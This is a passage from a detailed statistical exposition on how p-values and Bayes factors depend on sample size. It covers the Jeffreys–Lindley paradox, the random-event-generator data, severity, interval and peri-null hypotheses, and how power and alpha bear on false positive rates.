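With the zero-centred version, p = 0.01 gives a Bayes factor of 3.65 for 50 observations, which is moderate evidence for an effect, but 1/3.63 for 10,000, which is moderate evidence against one. A p-value of 0.05 starts to favour the null at about 42 observations, 0.01 at about 750 and 0.001 at about 50,000. Verbal labels for p-values, such as "strong" for 0.005, match the corresponding labels for Bayes factors only at about eight observations, where the Bayes factor is close to the highest that any bell curve centred on zero can give.

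The same non-significant p-value is stronger evidence for the null in a larger sample. Under the same prior, a p-value of 0.30 favours the null by about 4 to 1 with 50 observations and 41 to 1 with 5,000. Describing both results as "little or no evidence against the null" is correct but omits how strongly the larger study supports the null.

### Assumptions and accuracy

The approximation requires an estimate that is roughly normally distributed. The prior must be smooth, wide compared with the standard error, and give some probability to effects near the observed one. Any other unknown quantities in the model must either be unrelated to the effect or have vague priors. The p-value must not be corrected for multiple tests, because a correction changes the z calculated from it.

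The n in these formulas is the effective sample size, which is the number that makes the standard error equal to σ/√n when σ doesn't depend on how much data there is. For a single average it is just the number of observations, and for before-and-after measurements it is the number of pairs. For a comparison of two separate groups it is

n_eff = n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)

Two groups of 100 people have an effective sample size of 50, not 200. Splitting the same 200 people into groups of 190 and 10 reduces it to 9.5, because the smaller group limits the precision. In more complicated models the effective sample size can be hard to work out, so it is easier to use the version of the formula that contains the standard error.

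Aust and colleagues tested the approximation on 704 published t-tests, using a Cauchy prior with a scale of 1. The approximation differed from the standard default Bayes factor by more than a factor of 3 only in very small samples, where it understated strong evidence for an effect. It also agreed well with the usual Bayes factors in 39 published comparisons of proportions. These checks used the full formula with g(d), so they didn't directly test the shortcut 1/(3p√n). The shortcut also assumes one particular prior, so it doesn't suit a researcher who expects effects of around 0.1.

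### A hundred million random events

A laboratory at Princeton University spent years testing whether people could influence an electronic random-event generator by intention alone. The machine produced the equivalent of coin flips, and participants tried to push the results up or down. Out of 104,490,000 flips, 52,263,471 (50.018%) went in the intended direction. The excess over half is tiny, but with this many flips it gives a z of 3.61 and a p-value of 0.0003.

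In *Bayesian Analysis of Random Event Generator Data* (Jefferys, 1990), the astronomer William Jefferys (not Harold Jeffreys) used these data to argue that p-values can grossly overestimate the significance of such results. Suppose that under H1 every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so the prior's height is 1 everywhere. The standard error is 0.0000489 and exp(z²/2) is 686. Jeffreys's approximation then gives √(2π) × 0.0000489 × 1 × 686 = 0.084, so the data favour the null by about 12 to 1. With the somewhat different prior that Pericchi and Pereira prefer, the data favour the null by 18.7 to 1.

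York Dobyns, who worked at the laboratory, objected to the uniform prior. Dobyns (1992), in *On the Bayesian Analysis of REG Data*, used the argument that Bem and colleagues later made about precognition: effects that large would leave nothing to dispute. The uniform prior gives a 50% probability to success rates below 25% or above 75%, which anyone would notice after a few dozen flips. The same data give very different Bayes factors when H1 covers a narrower range:

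| Success rates that H1 treats as equally likely | BF10 |
|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 0.084 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.42 |
| 49% to 51% | 4.2 |
| 49.9% to 50.1% | 42 |
| 50% to 50.024% | 316 |

The last row is Dobyns's most favourable case among one-sided uniform priors. Nobody could have chosen that range without seeing the data, so 316 is an upper bound for this kind of prior, not a fair estimate. The row for 49% to 51% doesn't require hindsight, and it also favours an effect. The often-quoted 12 to 1 for the null depends on an H1 that nobody on either side believed.

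Dobyns also compared error rates. If the true success rate were 50.02% and the experiment had 150 million flips, a significance test at the 1% level would miss the effect 1% of the time, while an analyst with the uniform prior would wrongly favor the null 27% of the time. If the null were true, that analyst would wrongly favor an effect in only about 2 of every 100,000 studies, compared with 1 in 100 for the significance test. Which method is better depends on how common real effects are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

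Even a Bayes factor of 316 would only be evidence that the success rate isn't exactly 50%, and a slight flaw in a machine or procedure could produce an excess of 0.018 percentage points. Dobyns replied that comparing the "high" and "low" attempts cancels nearly all bias in the machine, so any flaw would have to vary with what the participants intended. That makes a faulty generator an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out mistakes in how people recorded or selected the data.

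### A trial that ends at half its planned size

In medicine the differences are usually much smaller. Suppose researchers expect a drug to reduce the rate of heart attacks from 15% to 10%, and plan a trial with about 680 patients in each group to get 80% power. Recruitment is slow, so the trial ends with half the planned patients, and the p-value is 0.05. The researchers may well feel that the same p-value from the full trial would have been better evidence.

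If the full trial has 80% power, the expected effect is 2.8 standard errors. Halving the number of patients makes the standard error √2 times larger, so the expected effect is 1.98 standard errors. The half-sized trial, with a z of 1.96, has therefore found almost exactly the effect the researchers planned for. A full trial with the same p-value would have found only 70% of that effect.

| H1 | BF10, half-sized trial | BF10, full trial |
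|---|---|---|
| Exactly the planned effect | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Half bell curve, spread equal to the planned effect | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Half bell curve, spread 30% of the planned effect | 2.4 | 3.0 |

If the researchers' expectations were realistic, the half-sized trial is slightly better evidence that the drug works, but the full trial is slightly better if true effects are usually much smaller than researchers hope. The Cochrane trials suggest that such shortfalls are common. In either case, halving the trial changes the Bayes factor less than 1.5-fold, and choosing a different H1 changes it much more.

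Most of the good reasons to be wary of small trials don't concern the strength of a given p-value. Small trials are often exploratory, so the drug may have had lower prior odds of working. Journals may also be more likely to ignore a small trial that finds nothing. A larger sample is still better to plan for, because it gives more power and a narrower confidence interval. The comparison here assumes that the trial ended for reasons unrelated to its results.

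### When the sample size drops out

The exact formula for the Bayes factor contains n and τ only in the product nτ². If τ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, this product stays the same, and the Bayes factor depends only on z. This is why the prior from the Cochrane trials gave both studies in the running example a Bayes factor of 1.8.

Cornfield's α-postulate, that equal p-values carry equal evidence whatever the sample size, can be sensible for studies of different questions. Suppose one team expects an effect of about 0.4 and recruits 50 people, while another team, studying a different question, expects an effect of about 0.04 and recruits 5,000. Each has roughly 80% power to detect the effect it expects. If each uses its expected effect as the prior spread τ, nτ² is 8 in both studies, and a p-value of 0.05 gives a Bayes factor of 1.8 in both. The postulate would hold here because each team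 matched its sample size to the effect it expected, but it fails when both studies test the same claim.

Sample size also hardly matters if the question is only about the direction of an effect. With a prior spread of 0.5 and no extra probability assigned to an effect of exactly zero, the probability of a wrong sign is 3.0% in the small study and 2.5% in the large one. The large study is therefore slightly more convincing about direction, even though its Bayes factor for the existence of an effect is only 0.19.

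## The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox and what it shows

In the study with 5,000 observations, a test at the 5% level rejects H0, but the Bayes factor with a prior spread of 0.5 favours H0 by about 5 to 1. The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox is the general form of this conflict. If the p-value and the effect prior stay fixed as the sample grows, the result eventually favours H0, and the evidence for H0 then increases without limit. This holds for any p-value, however small, and any smooth prior that gives some probability to effects near zero.

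Dennis Lindley made the paradox famous in a 1957 article, which showed that a result can be significant at the 5% level while H0 has a posterior probability of 95%, even if its prior probability was quite small. *On the Jeffreys–Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) calculates that with a unit-information prior, even prior odds and a z of 1.96, H0 reaches that probability at 16,818 observations. If H0 was considered ten times as likely as an effect beforehand, 164 observations are enough. With a smaller p-value, the conflict requires a larger sample. At a z of 5, the Bayes factor with the same unit-information prior starts to favour H0 at about 72 billion observations.

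The p-value and the Bayes factor measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Cousins (2014), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, compares the paradox to those of special relativity, which seem to defy common sense but are true.

The paradox also compares separate studies with the same p-value. Robert points out that z would not stay constant if one study kept growing. Suppose the large study continued to 50,000 observations. If the true effect were 0.028, z would rise to about 6.2 and the Bayes factor would favour an effect by about two million to 1. If the true effect were zero, z would typically fall to about 0.6 and the Bayes factor would favour H0 by about 90 to 1. The two methods agree with enough data, but a reader of the original study has to decide what to believe before those data exist.

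### Jeffreys's discovery

Lindley acknowledged that Harold Jeffreys had noticed the conflict earlier, but thought Jeffreys had not emphasised it. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, disagree, and trace the conflict through 16 articles and two books that Jeffreys published between 1935 and 1957. His work on it began in seismology, where he fitted a curve to the travel times of earthquake waves and had to decide whether the last term in the equation was real. In a 1934 letter to Fisher, he complained that the usual practice was to keep a term if it exceeded "some arbitrary multiple of its standard error", and said he wanted a rule with an argument behind it.

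The rule he derived had no constant multiple. In 1936 he published a table of the z at which the data favour neither hypothesis, based on the formula z² = ln(2n/π). Some of its values are:

| Observations | z needed to favour an effect |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.07 |
| 50 | 1.86 |
| 100 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 2.54 |
| 5,000 | 2.84 |
| 100,000 | 3.33 |

By this table, a z of 1.96 slightly favours an effect in the small study and counts against one in the large study.

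Jeffreys knew of one real case in which the difference mattered. Astronomers had estimated the motion of the node of Venus, a point where the planet's orbit crosses a reference plane. Their estimate differed from the prediction of Einstein's theory of gravity by 3.5 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.0004. But the estimate was based on 12,319 observations, and Jeffreys calculated that the data favoured chance by about 6 to 1. By his general table, a difference of 3.5 standard errors with that many observations would have counted as evidence of a real effect, so he presumably allowed for a wider range of possible effects here.

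The astronomer Arthur Eddington also attributed the discrepancy to chance, because it was the largest of 15. Jeffreys wrote to Fisher that the probability of at least one such deviation among 15 was only 0.006, and asked whether any statistician had ever dismissed so small a value on sight. Fisher was inclined to trust Eddington on astronomy, but said that 0.006 was ordinarily "amply small enough to claim significance". Jeffreys replied that he and Fisher would disagree only "once in a blue moon", and that both would then be a bit doubtful. He still held in his later work that such disagreements would be rare, which may be one reason other statisticians overlooked the conflict until Lindley stressed it.

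### Fixed thresholds

Jeffreys and Lindley both blamed the use of one significance level for every sample size. Lindley wrote that 5% in a small sample "does not mean the same" as 5% in a large one.

I. J. Good suggested a way to demonstrate this without an effect prior, and Wagenmakers and Ly give a version with small numbers. A bag contains ten balls, and H0 is that five are white. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. Three series of draws each give a p-value of about 0.006. The last column compares H0 with the hypothesis that six balls are white, the nearest alternative that could explain an excess of white.

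| White balls drawn | Share white | Probability of the data with six white balls, relative to five |
|---|---|---|
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 56 times as high |
| 429 of 780 | 55% | 0.9 times as high |
| 9,690 of 19,000 | 51% | 10⁻¹³⁵ times as high |

Rejecting H0 is reasonable after the first series but not after the third, because a bag with six white balls would almost never give as few as 51% white in 19,000 draws.

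The bag example works so well because the number of white balls must be a whole number. In most research, by contrast, the true effect could be arbitrarily close to zero, so some possible effect always fits the data better than H0. In both studies of the running example, the data are 6.8 times as likely under the best-fitting effect as under zero effect. The bag example therefore proves that a p-value doesn't have the same weight in every problem, but it doesn't establish how much weight p = 0.05 should have in the large study.

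Jeffreys also made an argument based on counting mistakes. Suppose H0 is true in half of all studies, and the true effects in the other half follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Among 1,000 studies with 5,000 observations each, a threshold of 0.05 produces about 25 false alarms and 22 missed effects. The threshold that minimises the total is the p-value at which the Bayes factor equals 1, about 0.008. It produces about 4 false alarms and 30 missed effects, or 34 mistakes instead of 47. With 50 observations per study, the best threshold is about 0.09.

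A frequentist can accept this argument, since it concerns only error rates. In 1953 Egon Pearson called it "quite legitimate" to lower alpha as the sample grows. Wagenmakers and Ly therefore describe a version of the paradox with two frequentists. One keeps alpha at 5% and minimises the rate of missed effects, while the other minimises a weighted sum of both error rates. In a large enough sample, the same data lead the first to reject H0 and the second to retain it.

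The best threshold depends on how common and how large real effects are, which researchers rarely know. Spanos (2019) argues in *Revisiting the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* that adjusting alpha for sample size can only be a crude rule of thumb, because power also depends on other things. Jeffreys admitted that nobody knows the ideal threshold, but argued that it can't be a fixed p-value, however effects are distributed. His argument holds if the distribution is the same at every sample size. But if researchers recruit large samples mainly to look for small effects, as in the Cochrane trials, a fixed threshold is easier to defend.

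### The width of the effect prior

Another response is that H1 predicted the data badly because its effect prior was too wide. The equation in Lindley's article left out the width of the range over which he had spread the possible effects. M. S. Bartlett corrected this within the year and pointed out that including the width made the probability of H0 "much more arbitrary". Lindley apologised for the slip, which didn't affect his examples.

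Robert considers the width of the prior more important than the disagreement between Bayesians and frequentists. Since the Bayes factor depends only on z and the product nτ², increasing n at a fixed z is equivalent to keeping a single observation and widening the prior. He therefore sees the paradox as a warning against very diffuse priors. He doesn't find it paradoxical that they favour H0, because someone who is completely undecided about the size of an effect has no definite alternative to choose over zero. Jeffreys had already written in 1935 that without any limit on the possible values, no number of observations would allow anyone to infer a difference.

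Narrowing the prior delays the conflict but doesn't remove it. For a z of 1.96, reducing the prior's spread from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the sample size at which the data start to favour H0 from 166 to about 16,600. Only a spread that shrinks as the sample grows avoids the conflict. Bartlett suggested letting it shrink, arguing that researchers plan large studies when they expect small effects.

Wagenmakers and Ly object that researchers also collect large samples because they have money or because online surveys are easy, and that observational studies may have no planned sample size. Their main objection is that H1 would become more and more like H0 as the sample grew, so no amount of data could strongly support H0. If researchers always set the prior spread to the effect that their study has 80% power to detect, the strongest possible evidence for H0 is 3 to 1, whether they have 50 observations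 or 50 million.

Narrowing the prior after seeing a small effect is worse. In the large study, setting the prior's spread to the observed effect of 0.028 would give a Bayes factor of 2.1 in favour of an effect. But an analyst who always set the spread to the observed effect could never get a Bayes factor above 1.13 in favour of H0, so no data could count more than slightly against H1.

This is a convincing reply to people who revise the prior afterwards, but it doesn't justify a wide prior. As in Lovric's second example, a team that chose a spread of 0.05 in advance would find that the large study slightly favours an effect. The paradox doesn't establish which spread was reasonable.

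### Nulls that are only approximately true

Many statisticians reject the idea that an effect could be exactly zero, and Cousins collects some of their remarks. Joseph Kadane had looked for about 15 years for a null hypothesis he could seriously believe, and had found only one, in a test of an astrologer. José Bernardo objected that putting a lump of prior probability at zero leads the analyst to wrongly accept H0 when the true effect is about one standard error from zero.

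In particle physics, by contrast, exact null hypotheses are common. Most physicists believe the photon's mass is exactly zero. Many proposed extensions of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, also reduce to the Standard Model if the strength of some new force is zero. Models of the detectors are imperfect, but Cousins argues that this doesn't make the underlying law false, and that much of an experimenter's skill lies in calibrating the detector well enough to test the law.

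Jeffreys defended exact nulls for a practical reason. In one of his examples, a breeding experiment produces 459 plants or animals of one type and 137 of another, while Mendel's 3 to 1 rule predicts 447 and 149. To predict the next experiment, a geneticist would use the 3 to 1 ratio rather than the observed 3.35 to 1. A researcher can retain H0 without being certain that it is exactly right if they expect it to predict better than the estimate.

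Cousins also shows that H0 need not be an exact point for the paradox to arise. It can arise whenever the range of effects that H0 allows is much narrower than the standard error, and the standard error is much smaller than the spread of effects under H1. The large study meets this condition if "zero" means any effect well below its standard error of 0.014. A small standard error can come from a better instrument as well as from a large sample, and some physics experiments have no well-defined n.

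Wagenmakers and Ly go further and remove the lump at zero altogether. They replace H0 with a "peri-null" hypothesis, in which the true effect follows a narrow bell curve around zero. If this curve has a spread of s and the effect prior under H1 has a larger spread of τ, the evidence for the peri-null at a fixed p-value approaches

**τ/s to 1**

as the sample grows. This is always greater than 1, so a large enough sample still favours the hypothesis of a near-zero effect, though the evidence for it now has a limit.

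With s = 0.02 and τ = 0.5, the limit is 25 to 1. The small study's Bayes factor hardly changes and still favours H1 by 1.6 to 1. The large study favours the peri-null over H1 by 11 to 1, about twice as strongly as it favours an effect of exactly zero. A true effect of 0.02 would make a z of 1.96 unremarkable in that study, so the peri-null predicts the result better than an exact zero does.

The proof refutes the common claim, which Lindley himself made, that the paradox needs probability to be concentrated on a single point. But it also makes the conflict much milder. The p-value of 0.05 is evidence against an effect of exactly zero, and the Bayes factor is evidence for an effect near zero, so both conclusions would be correct if the true effect were 0.02.

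The conflict disappears when the point null is replaced by an interval null that is wide compared with the standard error. An interval null is the claim that the true effect is too small to matter, say between −0.1 and 0.1. If the prior has a spread of 0.5 and no lump at zero, this claim has a prior probability of 16%. The small study lowers it to 12%, and the large study raises it to more than 99.99%. Frequentist methods lead to the same conclusions. The large study's 95% confidence interval, from 0 to 0.055, lies entirely inside the range, while the small study's interval, from 0 to 0.55, extends far beyond it. For a researcher who only cares about effects above 0.1, the large study is strong evidence that there is no effect of interest, despite its significant p-value.

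People who reject the use of exact nulls often prefer to ask whether an effect is positive or negative. Wagenmakers and Ly show that, even without p-values, a Bayesian's answer to this question can seem to conflict with the same Bayesian's answer about whether the effect exists. They constructed three data sets, with 20, 82 and 332 observations, that all favor a positive effect over a negative one by 48 to 1. The odds favoring an effect over no effect are 2 to 1, even, and 1 to 2, respectively. For the largest data set, the Bayesian can believe without contradiction that the effect is probably absent but almost certainly positive if it exists.

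### Severity

Mayo and Aris Spanos think the problem is how people interpret a rejection of H0. A good test detects smaller effects as the sample grows, so Spanos sees nothing wrong with a tiny effect becoming significant. He objects to treating the rejection as evidence for a particular, usually larger, effect, which he calls the "fallacy of rejection". He accuses users of Bayes factors of the "fallacy of acceptance", which is treating a lack of evidence against H0 as evidence for it.

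Their remedy is to turn Mayo's standard of good evidence, described earlier, into a number called severity. For the claim that the true effect exceeds some value δ₁, this is the probability of a smaller estimate than the observed one if the true effect were exactly δ₁. In the running example,

**severity = Φ(z − √n × δ₁)**

where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve below x. For the claim that the effect exceeds 0.05, the small study gives Φ(1.96 − 0.35) = Φ(1.61), or 0.95. The large study gives Φ(1.96 − 3.54) = Φ(−1.58), or 0.06.

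| Claim about the true effect | Severity, n = 50 | Severity, n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Greater than 0 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Greater than 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Greater than 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Greater than 0.1 | 0.89 | below 0.001 |
| Greater than 0.2 | 0.71 | below 0.001 |

If the true effect were 0.05, the large study would have given a bigger estimate 94% of the time, so its result is poor evidence for an effect that large, while the small study's result is good evidence for one. The calculation therefore accounts for sample size without a prior.

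Spanos applies his criticism to an invented example from a 1997 paper by Stone. A theory predicts that exactly 20% of particle collisions are of type A, and physicists observe 106,298 such collisions out of 527,135, or 20.165%. The p-value is 0.0027. If H1 treats every proportion from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the Bayes factor favours the theory by 8 to 1. But the data also favour every other proportion between about 19.96% and 20.37% over this H1. The Bayes factor is largest for 20.165%, at 89 times its value for 20%. Spanos concludes that the 8 to 1 Bayes factor is not evidence for 20% in particular. By the formula above, the severity is about 0.88 for the claim that the true proportion exceeds 20.1%, and 0.26 for the claim that it exceeds 20.2%.

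A Bayesian can answer that the theory predicted 20% before the experiment, whereas nobody would have predicted 20.165%. Robert makes a similar point in reply to an earlier paper by Spanos. A null value is special because somebody had a reason to single it out before seeing the data. This justifies treating 20% differently from nearby values, but it doesn't justify an H1 that puts only 0.4% of its probability between 19.96% and 20.37%.

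Robert also objects that severity depends on a decision about which departures from H0 are large enough to matter. Researchers have to make that decision, but they can show the severity for a range of values, as in the table. A bigger problem appears in the table's first row, where the severity for the claim that there is any positive effect is 0.975 in both studies, as the p-value would suggest. Severity prevents readers from mistaking a small effect for a large one, but it doesn't distinguish the two studies as evidence that an effect exists.

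### Objections to the Bayes factor

Huisman (2022), in *Are P-values and Bayes factors valid measures of evidential strength?*, attributes the paradox to a flaw in the Bayes factor. He argues that if H0 is false, the probability that a valid measure reaches any given level of evidence against H0 should rise with n. The p-value meets this condition because its distribution depends only on √n times the true effect, so small p-values become more common as the sample grows.

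The Bayes factor can favour the null hypothesis (H0) even when there is a small true effect. Huisman uses a prior spread of 1 and a true effect of 0.1. With a single observation, the Bayes factor has a 24% chance of favouring an effect. This chance falls to about 10% at 35 observations and returns to 24% only at about 276. The average logarithm of the Bayes factor shows increasing support for H0, which is false here, until 98 observations, when it corresponds to odds of almost 4 to 1 for H0.

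Huisman calculates that a just-significant result in a study with more than about 1,500 observations implies an effect so small that the Bayes factor does not yet support it. He concludes that the Bayes factor, not the p-value, causes the paradox.

The failure he describes depends heavily on the prior on the effect size. If the prior spread is 0.1 instead of 1, the chance of favouring an effect rises steadily, from 32% with one observation to 36% with 35 and 63% with 276. With a spread of 1, H1 predicts effects much larger than 0.1, so in moderate samples H0 predicts the data better than H1, even though H0 is false.

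Huisman's full condition is also very demanding. Without any data, a measure of evidence should be neutral. If it can support H0, it will sometimes do so when the true effect is tiny, and it will then be more misleading than it was with no data. Only a measure that can never support H0, such as the p-value, avoids this, and Huisman himself lists that inability among the p-value's shortcomings. He also accepts that the Bayes factor supports the correct hypothesis in very large samples. His result is still a useful warning for people who plan small studies of small effects with a default prior, because they will often find mild support for a false null.

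Simonsohn (2019), in *Hyp-Chart, the Missing Link Between P-values and Bayes Factors*, objects that the default Bayes factor can switch from supporting H0 to supporting H1 as the sample grows, even when the observed effect stays the same. In his example, two groups differ by 0.15 standard deviations. With 150 people per group, the Bayes factor is below 1/3 and supports H0, but with 750 per group it is 3.7 and supports an effect. With the default prior, any nonzero estimate that supports H0 at one sample size will support H1 at a larger one. He finds it natural for a p-value to move from "don't know" to "false" as the sample grows, but he describes the Bayes factor as moving from "true" to "false".

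Bayesians can reply, as Simonsohn anticipates, that the two studies provide different data even though both estimate an effect of 0.15. With 150 people per group, the standard error is 0.115, so the estimate is 1.3 standard errors from zero. With 750 per group, it is 2.9 standard errors from zero, which fits H0 poorly. A Bayes factor of 1/3 is also too weak to justify calling H0 "true". Someone who initially gave an effect a 50% probability would give it 25% after the smaller study and 79% after the larger one.

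His criticism of default priors is stronger. The smaller study's data are 2.1 times as probable if the true effect is 0.2 as if it is zero. The Bayes factor nevertheless supports H0, because H1 also includes large effects and effects in the wrong direction, which the researchers may have had no reason to expect. In another of his examples, with 500 people per group and a p-value of 0.02, the data are 11 times as probable if the true effect is 0.2 as if it is zero, but few readers would guess this from the Bayes factor, which is 1. Simonsohn recommends a chart that compares every possible effect size with zero, much like the likelihood function that Lew proposed. Readers can then judge the effects they care about without adopting the default prior.

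### Reporting more than the p-value

Hardly anyone in this dispute would defend a p-value reported on its own, though they disagree about what evidence is. Cousins finds seemingly universal agreement that a single p-value is at best "a woefully incomplete summary of the data". Jeffreys complained in 1937 that published papers often omitted the number of observations, which he needed to apply his tests. Spanos attributes the trouble with large samples to people detaching results from their context, including the power of the test. Simonsohn prefers confidence intervals.

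A complete report of the large study would give the estimate (0.028) and its standard error (0.014) along with the p-value. With the estimate and standard error, but not with "p = 0.05" alone, readers can calculate the severity of any claim about the effect's size, test whether the effect is too small to matter, or compute a Bayes factor using their own prior for the effect.

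## What "significant" alone tells us, and whether low power lowers credibility

Papers and news reports often say only that a result was significant, so readers know that the p-value was below 0.05 but not its exact value. The Bayes factor for a result known only to have a p-value below 0.05 can be many times larger than the Bayes factor for a p-value of exactly 0.05.

### Power divided by alpha

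The Bayes factor for a significant result is its probability under H1, which is the study's power, divided by its probability under H0, which is alpha:

**BF10 for "p below alpha" = power / alpha**

With alpha at 0.05, power divided by alpha is 0.80/0.05 = 16 for a study with 80% power and 4 for a study with 20% power. If the prior odds of an effect are 1 to 10, a significant result raises them to 1.6 to 1 (a 62% probability) in the high-powered study and 0.4 to 1 (29%) in the low-powered one. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) calls this quantity the "rejection ratio" and recommends that researchers report it when they present a study's design. The ratio can't exceed 20 at the 5% level, because power can't exceed 100%.

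Now suppose the paper gives the p-value as exactly 0.05, and H1 specifies a single effect size. Let μ be the z that this effect would produce on average, which is √n times the effect size. A two-sided p-value of 0.05 can come from a z of 1.96 or −1.96. Under H0 the two are equally likely, but under H1 almost all such results have the same sign as the effect. The Bayes factor is therefore about half of what it would be for z = 1.96 alone:

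BF10 for "p = 0.05" ≈ ½ × exp(1.96μ − μ²/2) = 3.4 × exp(−(μ − 1.96)²/2)

It is largest when μ is 1.96, which corresponds to 50% power, and it falls as μ moves away from 1.96 in either direction. With 20% power μ is about 1.12, and with 80% power it is 2.80. Both are 0.84 away from 1.96, so both give a Bayes factor of 2.4. The probabilities in this table are for prior odds of 1 to 10:

| Power | BF10 if p is below 0.05 | Probability of an effect | BF10 if p = 0.05 | Probability of an effect |
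|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 29% | 2.4 | 19% |
| 50% | 10 | 50% | 3.4 | 25% |
| 80% | 16 | 62% | 2.4 | 19% |
| 95% | 19 | 66% | 0.9 | 8% |

Knowing that the result was also in the predicted direction roughly doubles all these Bayes factors. This is why a z of 1.96 gave a Bayes factor of 4.8, not 2.4, in the earlier example of a study planned for 80% power.

The two kinds of Bayes factor differ because "p below 0.05" covers everything from a borderline result to a p-value of one in a billion. The Bayes factor for "p below 0.05" is the average of the Bayes factors for all the exact p-values in that range. With 80% power, that average is 16, while the Bayes factors for exact p-values are about 100 at p = 0.001, 13 at 0.01 and 2.4 at 0.05. A p-value of 0.05 is the least convincing result that still counts as significant.

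Bayarri and colleagues illustrate the difference with a trial of an HIV vaccine in Thailand. Of about 16,400 people, half received the vaccine, and 51 of them became infected, compared with 74 in the placebo group. The trial had 45% power for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so learning only that the result was significant would favour the vaccine by 9 to 1. The actual z was 2.06, which gives a Bayes factor of 4.0 with an effect prior based on the trial team's expectations. No effect prior could give more than 8.4, the Bayes factor for the single best-fitting effect.

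Knowing only that a result is "significant" can also understate the evidence. In another of their examples, 71 Asian-American students chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, and some had first answered questions about their family background. The experiment had only 19% power for a plausible effect of 0.26, so "significant" alone gives a Bayes factor of 3.8. But the p-value was 0.001, which gives a Bayes factor of about 10 for an effect of exactly 0.26.

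### Royall's puzzle

In 1986 the statistician Richard Royall pointed out that respected authors contradict each other about how sample size affects the evidence a p-value provides. Saint-Mont (2018), in *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests*, quotes two of them. Peto and colleagues considered an equal p-value "usually stronger evidence" when it comes from a large trial, while Bakan wrote that "one can be more confident with a small N than a large N". When D'Agostino McGowan (2018), in *p-value thoughts*, put the question to her Twitter followers, about three-quarters found the large study more convincing, though she would have voted for the small one.

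Much of the contradiction disappears once it is clear what the reader knows. Here are the Bayes factors for the two studies in the running example, with a prior spread of 0.5:

| What the reader knows | BF10, n = 50 | BF10, n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| p was below 0.05 | 12 | 19 |
| p was 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.19 |

The power in the top row is averaged over the effect prior, and is 59% for the small study and 96% for the large one. If we know only that a result was significant, it is stronger evidence for H1 when it comes from the large study, because that study would detect almost any effect that H1 allows, and both studies have the same false positive rate. But a p-value of exactly 0.05 is stronger evidence for H1 in the small study, because when the effect prior is spread out, the same p-value becomes weaker evidence as the sample grows.

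This only partly supports the claim by Peto and colleagues, because they were writing about "a given P-value" rather than significance in general. They could still be right if the likely effects are very small, or if researchers run many small trials and publish only the successes.

D'Agostino McGowan thinks the answer also depends on whether the studies test the same treatment. In her simulated trials of blood pressure drugs, if the drugs are different, a small trial with the same p-value as a large one points to a bigger effect, so she would rather take the drug from the small trial. But if both trials test one drug that lowers blood pressure by only 0.1 points, a trial with 16 people needs an estimate of about 1.4 points, 14 times too large, to reach a p-value of 0.0005, so she would trust the large trial. This is a good reason to prefer the large trial's estimate of the effect, but whether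 there is an effect is a separate question.

When power is very high, a significant result can be evidence for H0. If H0 is true, 1% of p-values fall between 0.04 and 0.05. In a blog post, Daniël Lakens (2015) calculates that this share is only 1.1% if there is an effect and the study has 95% power to detect it. With 50% power, a p-value between 0.16 and 0.17 also has a probability of 1.1%, so the two results are equally weak evidence for an effect, although only the first is significant. Above 96% power, a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 favours H0. Reaching 96% power for a true effect of 0.2 takes about 690 people in each of two groups.

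Lakens suggests that researchers with such samples could write "p = 0.041, which does not provide support for our hypothesis". This is right if they hypothesized an effect of the size used in the power calculation. But a smaller effect may still fit the data better than zero does, as an effect of 0.03 would in the study with 5,000 observations.

### How many significant findings are false

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used power and alpha to judge whole fields of research. He wrote R for the number of real relationships a field tests, divided by the number of non-existent ones. The probability that a significant finding is true is then

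power × R / (power × R + alpha)

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, pointed out that this is Bayes' rule in odds form, with R as the prior odds and power/alpha as the Bayes factor. A significant finding is more likely true than false if power × R is greater than alpha. With 80% power, there must be at least one real relationship for every 16 non-existent ones, and with 20% power, at least one for every four. Ioannidis concluded that the smaller the studies in a field, the less likely its findings are to be true.

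The low power in this calculation is realistic. In 2013 Katherine Button and colleagues estimated that the median power of neuroscience studies was between about 8% and 31%. The pharmacologist David Colquhoun called this "disastrously low" in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*. If that range is right, a significant result from a typical study has a Bayes factor between 1.6 and 6.2. With prior odds of 1 to 10, the probability of a real effect is between 14% and 38%.

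These calculations leave out the exact p-value, which was one of the main objections in Goodman and Greenland (2007), *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*. The omission matters in Ioannidis's own example, a study of 100,000 gene variants of which about ten are linked to schizophrenia. He calculated that, with 60% power, a p-value "barely crossing the 0.05 threshold" makes a link about 12 times more probable. But 12 is 0.60/0.05, the average over all significant results. A p-value that barely crosses the threshold makes a link only about 3.3 times more probable.

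Ioannidis (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that his equations work with any p-value in place of 0.05. He added that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. But replacing 0.05 with the observed p-value gives too high a Bayes factor, because the calculation also counts smaller p-values that the study didn't produce. A study with 80% power at the 5% level has 31% power at the 0.1% level, so for p = 0.001 this method gives 0.31/0.001, or about 310, while the exact Bayes factor is 100.

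Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, insists on the exact p-value. He calls the probability that a significant result is a false alarm the "false positive risk", which is one minus the probability of an effect. His main example is a t-test with 16 people in each of two groups, a true effect of one standard deviation and 78% power. The false positive risks for a p-value close to 0.05 are:

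| Prior probability of an effect | Counting all p-values up to 0.05 | Counting only p-values close to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 26% |
| 10% | 36% | 76% |

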